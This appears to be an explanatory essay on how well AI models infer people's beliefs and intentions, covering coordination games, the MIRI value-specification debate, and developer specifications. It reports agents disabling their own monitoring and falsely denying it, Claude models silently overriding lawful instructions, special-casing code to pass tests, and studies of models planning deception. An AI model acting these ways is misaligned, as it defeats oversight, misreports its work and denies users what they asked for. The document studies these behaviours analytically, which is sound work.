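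Models did better as listeners in the clue game from *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), where the best ones guessed the intended number about as accurately as people did, without special prompting. The clue-giver in that game tries to be as clear as possible, while people on the telephone often don't.

### Choosing the same word without talking

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues at Google (2026) designed a game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, in which a model has to act on what its partner knows. A Schelling point is a choice people can converge on without communicating, because each expects the other to find it the obvious one.

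Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and a list of four words, in random order. They cannot communicate, and they win if they choose the same word. In one game, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The researchers vary who knows the other player's profession, but each player always knows what the other has been told.

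When both know, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both professions. The most interesting case is the one in which the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor:

1. The surgeon does not know that her partner is a tailor, so she has no reason to choose "fabric" or to look for a word that suits them both.
2. She does know that her partner knows she is a surgeon. The word that points to her profession is "scalpel", so she should choose that.
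3. The tailor knows what the surgeon has been told, and so can predict her choice. He should ignore the words that suit his own trade and choose "scalpel" too.

When neither knows, Rocca and colleagues argue that both should choose "bicycle", the common word that has nothing to do with either profession.

They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a smaller Gemini model and 12 open models with between 1 and 31 billion parameters. Each model played ten pairs of professions in all three states of knowledge with each of three prompts, for a total of 90 games per model and 1,260 overall. The first prompt was to give only the word, the second was to reason step by step, and the third was to think about what the other player would do given what each of them knew. The table shows how often both players chose the expected word.

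| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | "Stitches" | Nearly 100% | Less than half |
| Only the tailor | "Scalpel" | Nearly 100% | About 20% to 30% |
| Neither player | "Bicycle" | Struggled unless told to think about the other player | About 10% to 30% if told to think about the other player, otherwise almost never |

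Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word about 6% of the time. Most models therefore did slightly better than chance when only one player knew.

The most common mistake in that case was for the tailor to choose "fabric" or "stitches" because he overlooked that the surgeon did not know his profession. One model playing the tailor wrote that she did know it, right after being told in the prompt that she did not. It treated private knowledge as shared, as Betty's two friends would if each assumed that the other had also heard she was coming to town. When neither player knew the other's profession, players most often erred by choosing the word for their own profession, as if their partner would find it equally obvious.

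The models sometimes made the correct choice through faulty reasoning. One model playing a tailor chose "scalpel" because both professions require precision. In many of the failed games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose different words, which is another example of the literal–functional gap. Asking models to reason reduced accidental matches on other words, but only the most capable models then matched more often on the expected word.

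The study is a pilot, and Gemini's lead is less certain than it looks. Each score for a given prompt and state of knowledge comes from ten games, and two of the ten pairs are a tailor and a surgeon with almost the same words. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists and classified the errors, so the expected answers follow Gemini's own associations. No people have played the game yet, and they might well choose differently. For instance, when neither player knows, one could argue for "stitches" because it is the only word related to two of the others.

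The instructions also asked the players only to match. If both had chosen whichever word came first in the alphabet, they would have won every game without considering anyone's knowledge. The study would have counted most of those wins as accidental. It is therefore a more direct test of whether models reason in a particular way than of whether they can coordinate.

### Predicting an opponent

The players in the word game have one chance and no past behaviour to learn from. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) studied repeated games of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two options at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. The models played 50-round matches against computer programs, some of which form beliefs about what the other player will do next. The researchers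 ran these programs, so they knew exactly what those beliefs were in every round.

To do well, a model has to work out what its opponent expects and then respond. Suppose you are hiding and the seeker thinks there is a 70% chance that you will go left. It will probably look on the left, so you should go right. This step is easy once you know the 70%, which you would have to infer from earlier rounds. (The same skill could help a system to mislead people.)

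Xie and colleagues tested the two steps separately. On 54 decisions from recorded matches, GPT-5.4 chose the better option 66.7% of the time when it used its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers gave it the opponent's actual belief. In a separate set of 24 matches, its estimates had an average squared error of 0.027. Always answering 50% would have given a smaller error, 0.013. In these tests, the model used beliefs well but inferred them badly, which is the opposite of the problem that *SimpleToM* describes.

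This may be partly because the true belief almost reveals the answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule could turn that belief into a choice, so the 96.3% does not show that GPT-5.4 represented the opponent as having beliefs. The estimates were also hard to make because the model had to infer a probability from a few rounds without knowing what kind of opponent it faced.

Models could also improve their play without getting better at inferring beliefs. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, lost by an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker against one of the most sophisticated programs. After training on examples of good moves, it won by 2.3. But a version trained in a similar way still estimated the opponent's beliefs less accurately than it would have by always answering 50%. Another model, trained by reinforcement learning, probably learned to exploit its opponent's habit.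 It won by 38 points as seeker against a program that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one, but lost by about 9 against GPT-5.4.

One possible remedy is to have the model write down a prediction before it chooses. Xie and colleagues cite work by Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) in which this improved coordination between players in repeated games. The results in hide-and-seek were mixed. When GPT-5.4 had to describe its opponent's strategy and predict the next move, it scored about 9 points more per match as hider against one of the most sophisticated programs, but there was no clear difference when it was the seeker. With the same requirement, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points less as seeker and 32 less as hider against the program that repeats winning moves.

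A game with two options provides limited evidence about a player's beliefs. Estimates of 51% and 99% lead to the same choice, and a player with a belief about the opponent may choose the same option as one who habitually copies the opponent's last move. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend games in which a player who tracks beliefs would choose differently from one who reacts to recent moves.

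## Does an AI that understands people's intentions serve them?

In hide-and-seek, a player works out what the opponent expects in order to win, not to help. Skill at inferring intentions therefore doesn't tell us whether a system will serve anybody. That depends on three things:

- whether the system knows what a person wants;
- whether it is disposed to act on that knowledge in the person's interest;
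- whether it does so reliably, including in unfamiliar situations and when nobody is checking.

To serve people, an AI must understand what they want, be disposed to help, and reliably act on what it knows. A swindler may know exactly what his victim wants and have no intention of providing it. A devoted but forgetful assistant knows what his employer wants and tries to do it, but lets her down every few weeks. In an assistance game, the robot is disposed to help by definition, because it receives the same reward as the person. Developers of real systems have to produce that disposition through training, and a trained system may still fail to use what it knows. In Kwon's study, models that represented a sender's wish for recognition often offered feedback anyway.

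### Which part is hard?

Years before language models could hold a conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote an essay about a genie that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out of the building. The person did not specify that she should survive unhurt, and a complete wish would have to cover everything else the person values.

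Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that language models had made one part of this problem easier. Researchers at MIRI called it value identification. It means specifying a function that takes any outcome and returns its value, and that matches people's own judgements closely enough for a machine to pursue it safely. His argument runs roughly as follows:

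1. MIRI's researchers expected value identification to be hard, mainly because human values are complex.
2. GPT-4 usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and usually does what people mean instead of what they literally say.
3. It gives its judgements openly when asked, so developers could use the answers of a later model as the function.
4. Value identification, to about the standard of an ordinary person's judgement, is therefore easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested.

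Barnett describes the other side in what he calls a rough caricature, which he admits could be unfair. In it, Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger reply that they never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the difficulty is making it care about them. They add that being able to point an AI in any chosen direction is about 99% of the problem, and choosing the right direction is the remaining 1%. Barnett also quotes Soares, who wrote that most of the problem seemed to him to be "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all".

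MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, illustrates this with contraception. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. A machine could likewise work out what its designers intended and have no reason to adopt it as a goal. The analogy shows that understanding a goal is not enough to make a machine pursue it, but it doesn't show how likely a trained model is to lack the right goals, because developers, unlike natural selection, can adjust the training when they dislike the result.

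The old documents support both sides. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a portrayal of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett seems right that MIRI's researchers expected trouble both with specifying goals and with making a machine pursue them. But the 2017 agenda also proposed that machines learn human preferences from data, much as they learn to recognise cats, and language models have done something similar.

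Barnett concedes that MIRI's researchers never expected an AI to be unable to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky had endorsed a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

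Bensinger's concession matters because he had argued, in an essay about a genie that knows but doesn't care, that programmers have to write a goal into a simple early system before it can understand what they mean. Even once the system could understand them, he argued, it would keep pursuing the goal as written. If a system can understand ordinary language before it becomes powerful, its developers no longer have to write the goal in a form that a simple program can use, but they still have to get the system to adopt the goal.

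### Two remaining disagreements

One disagreement is whether ordinary human judgement is a high enough standard. Barnett thinks Yudkowsky's essay implied this standard, since the essay asks only for the judgements the person making the wish would make. That is a fair reading, but a judge who is good enough for everyday questions may not be good enough when a machine searches for the outcome that judge rates highest.

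Suppose a model wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. If somebody shows it ten harmful plans, it has a 99% chance of rejecting them all. But a program that generates a million harmful plans and keeps the ones the model approves will end up with about a thousand. A human judge with the same error rate would approve just as many, so matching human accuracy doesn't remove the danger. How serious the danger is depends on how many plans the program searches and whether anyone checks the ones it selects.

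The other disagreement is about what a model's good behaviour is evidence of. Barnett distinguishes value identification from mere understanding because a model that only understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. His argument therefore relies on the model being disposed to answer honestly. GPT-4's behaviour in ordinary conversations is some evidence that it has this disposition there. His critics can accept that and still doubt that a more capable model would answer honestly when it had something to gain by lying.

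### What developers ask for

Developers now publish descriptions of how their models should treat people's intentions. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains the latest version. Because models increasingly face situations that specific instructions do not cover, the company wants them to do more than interpret those instructions. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

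Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as defining this as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people want, but models should also consider earlier conversations, stored memories and other context. When instructions conflict, models follow a chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

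An AI that knows more about a person can also fail them in new ways. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT she is pregnant and later, in a different conversation, asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT might use what it knows to suggest a suitable place, but it also has to infer that she told it about the pregnancy in confidence and leave that out of the message.

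In passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in situations the user did not anticipate. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI gives the example of a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility and help the user think about it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

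Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, approves of this discussion but complains that many of the new examples in the Spec are too easy. In these examples, several considerations point to the same answer, so the examples don't show what a model should do when they conflict. The angry email example becomes harder if the user has regretted sending the last three and now says "Just send it." Judging by the quoted passages, the model should mention the concern and then send the email, even if it predicts with high confidence that the user will regret it.

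*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

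They also distinguish what a person is asking for from the purpose behind it and from standards too obvious to mention. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug in a program presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. The user probably also expects Claude to keep using the same programming language. If Claude thinks the user's way of fixing the bug is wrong, it can object, but should still try to do it that way.

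Neither company says that its models always behave like this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Askell and colleagues give a similar warning about Claude.

### One request, three readings

Askell and colleagues discuss the request "edit my code so the tests don't fail". Programmers write tests that run a program on a known input and check the result. Suppose an online shop offers a 10% discount, but its program mistakenly takes off only 1%. A test checks that a £60 order costs £54, and it fails because the program charges £59.40. The table shows what could result from three different readings of the request.

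| Reading | What the model changes | Price of a £60 order | Price of an £80 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original program) | Nothing | £59.40 | £79.20 |
| Literal | Adds a line that charges £54 whenever an order comes to £60 | £54 | £79.20 |
| Over-free | Corrects the percentage, and ends the discount on orders above £70 to protect the shop's profits | £54 | £80 |
| Sensible | Corrects the percentage | £54 | £72 |

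All three edited programs pass the test, as the user requested, so the user can't tell them apart by the test result. They behave differently only when a customer places an order of another size. If the model thinks the shop is losing money on large orders, it can say so and leave the discount unchanged. If it can't find a proper fix, Askell and colleagues want it to tell the user instead of writing a special case for the test.

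A model that adds the special case may not understand what tests are for, or it may understand and add it anyway because its training rewarded passing tests. Similarly, the change that takes too many liberties could come from misunderstanding what the shopkeeper wants or from the model putting its own judgment above the shopkeeper's.

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, measured how often models silently override instructions, meaning that they weaken or alter an instruction without flagging the change. He gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as to draft payment terms the parties had already negotiated or to write a staff policy.

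| Model | Silent overrides |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| Average of the 13 models other than Claude | 5.8% |

The two Claude models silently changed instructions most often in legal work, where they changed 70.8% of them, compared with 19.9% for the other models. Anthropic warns against this in its own guidance, so describing good behaviour in writing evidently does not ensure it.

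The results do not show why the models made the changes. A model might understand a manager exactly and still soften a harsh staff policy out of concern for the staff. Whether or not that concern is reasonable, hiding the change prevents the manager from accepting or rejecting it. AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of its overrides, and in 75.4% of these cases it agreed that it had substituted its own judgement. Those answers may be unreliable, since a model may agree with an accusation because the user keeps making it.

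### Misreading or disregard?

Similar doubts arise when the stakes are higher. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its agents had considered whether to keep safety monitoring in place, taken routine instructions as permission to weaken it, and in one case falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents were too determined to finish the job, but said it had no "satisfying explanation".

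The agents may have misread their instructions, or they may have understood that nobody wanted the monitoring weakened and gone ahead. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why both could lead to the same action. Finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent, and switching off a monitor that the user wants to keep would cost the user 100. The agent switches it off if 10 is more than

(weight it gives to the user's interests) × (probability that the user objects) × 100.

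| | Weight given to the user | Probability that the user objects | Cost the agent counts | Switches it off? | If the user says to keep it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that misreads | 1 | 0.05 | 5 | Yes | Cost is 100, so it stops |
| Agent that disregards | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4.75 | Yes | Cost is 5, so it carries on |

One agent cares fully about the user but is badly mistaken about what the user wants, while the other is nearly right but hardly cares. This is a simple case of a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved is general.

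The last column suggests an experiment in which the user clearly tells the agent to keep the monitor on. If the agent switches it off anyway, it probably did not misunderstand. If it obeys, it may still not care what the user wants. An agent that disregards the user will also obey if it expects someone to notice and punish it, and a clear instruction may itself be a sign that someone is watching.

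We can't settle the question from the agents' own statements either. They considered whether to keep the monitoring, so they had not simply overlooked it. But people talk themselves into believing they have permission for what they want to do, and a model's written reasoning might work similarly. The false denial looks like concealment, but language models also make false statements about their own work when they have no obvious motive to hide anything, as ChatGPT did about Guinzburg's essays.

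Barnett predicted in 2023 that AI systems of the near future would not fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron. Whether the monitoring incidents count against him depends on whether the agents understood their instructions. An agent that misread routine instructions is rather like Mickey's broom, while one that understood them and went ahead anyway is closer to what Barnett's critics fear.

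### Understanding as a means of deception

A swindler has to know what the victim believes, what would change the victim's mind and what would arouse suspicion, and a teacher needs much the same knowledge about a pupil. The rational speech act model doesn't require the meaning a speaker tries to convey to be true. If the speaker knows that the prize is under the blue circle but wants the listener to look under the green square, then under the formula with α = 1 she says "green" two-thirds of the time, the same as if the prize were under the green square.

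Deception does not require words. In Grice's example, the man with the handkerchief misleads the detective by arranging what the detective will see. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether language models can plan such arrangements.

In a reversed version of the story of Sally's marble, the model received a list of beliefs that the characters should end up with, instead of reading about Sally and answering questions. It could send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their properties, but it could not tell the characters anything. To give Sally a false belief, it could let her see the marble in the basket, send her out and move the marble to the box.

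Some goals concerned beliefs about beliefs. For example, the model might have to make Anne wrong about what Sally thinks:

1. It lets both of them see the marble in the basket and then sends Sally out.
2. It moves the marble to the box while Anne watches.
3. It sends Anne out and brings Sally back to see the marble in the box.

Anne now thinks that Sally still expects to find the marble in the basket, but Sally knows where it is.

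Slater and colleagues used 120 sets of goals in each of five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, making 600 tasks. Forty people each did 15 tasks in a click-and-drag version, after passing two simple tasks that showed they could use it. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and four versions of Claude, all more than a year old by December 2026.

GPT-5 succeeded at about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the human participants. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. In the question version, the model read a story in which the characters already had the required beliefs, and had to answer every question about them correctly.

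| Model | Answered the questions | Produced the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Three of the models again showed the literal–functional gap: they were much better at describing beliefs than at producing them. GPT-5 did not show this gap, and in 74 tasks it succeeded by acting but failed the question version. Its answers to questions about stories would therefore have been little help in judging how well it could mislead people.

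Every model, like the people, was better at producing true beliefs than false ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of those on a true-belief task. Slater and colleagues see this as a good sign for safety, since models may be better at using the skill honestly than deceptively. But this is only limited reassurance, because the gap reflects difficulty rather than reluctance. To produce a false belief, the model has to keep a character from seeing something, which makes the task harder. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable of the six models.

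The study measured ability in a very simple world, where the characters went wherever the model sent them, never became suspicious and had no motives of their own. The researchers also assigned every goal, so Slater and colleagues make clear that the results provide no evidence about when a model would choose to deceive anyone. Producing a false belief is also not always wrong. Their examples of it range from a company that keeps journalists from learning about a product before its launch to an agent that frames another agent for its own misconduct by making misleading evidence easy to find.

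Manipulation may not require a false belief. A salesperson who knows that a customer is lonely can say only true things and still exploit that loneliness. Flattery also depends on inferring what someone wants to hear. According to Constantin, the new Model Spec says that models should not tell people what they seem to want to hear, so a model needs to tell whether someone wants reassurance or the truth, and sometimes disappoint them.

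### The harm that poor understanding does

Making AI systems worse at understanding people would not necessarily make them safer. In the examples of the genie, the broom and the special case for a £60 order, the harm involves no ill will, and there would be less of it if whoever carried out the request understood it and cared about its purpose. Refusing or doing very little is not a safe alternative either. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", because people who needed the help go without it.

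Poor understanding also causes failures between parties who both want to cooperate. Bob and Alice could have kept refusing each other after a single mistake, and many pairs in the word game failed to match although both players wanted to. An assistant with information that a friend's plane is late will mention it only if it infers that the user doesn't know.

Protecting people from deception takes the same ability to infer intentions. To warn a user about a fraudulent message, an assistant has to work out what the sender wants the user to believe and why the user might believe it. The assistant also needs this ability to respect people's choices. If a user wants to send an angry email, it has to judge whether that is a firm decision or a passing mood before deciding whether to raise a concern.

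Better understanding therefore helps when a system is disposed to serve people, and can make matters worse when it is not. If OpenAI's agents misread their instructions, understanding better what people meant would have prevented the incidents. If they understood and went ahead anyway, better understanding could help the next agent avoid notice.
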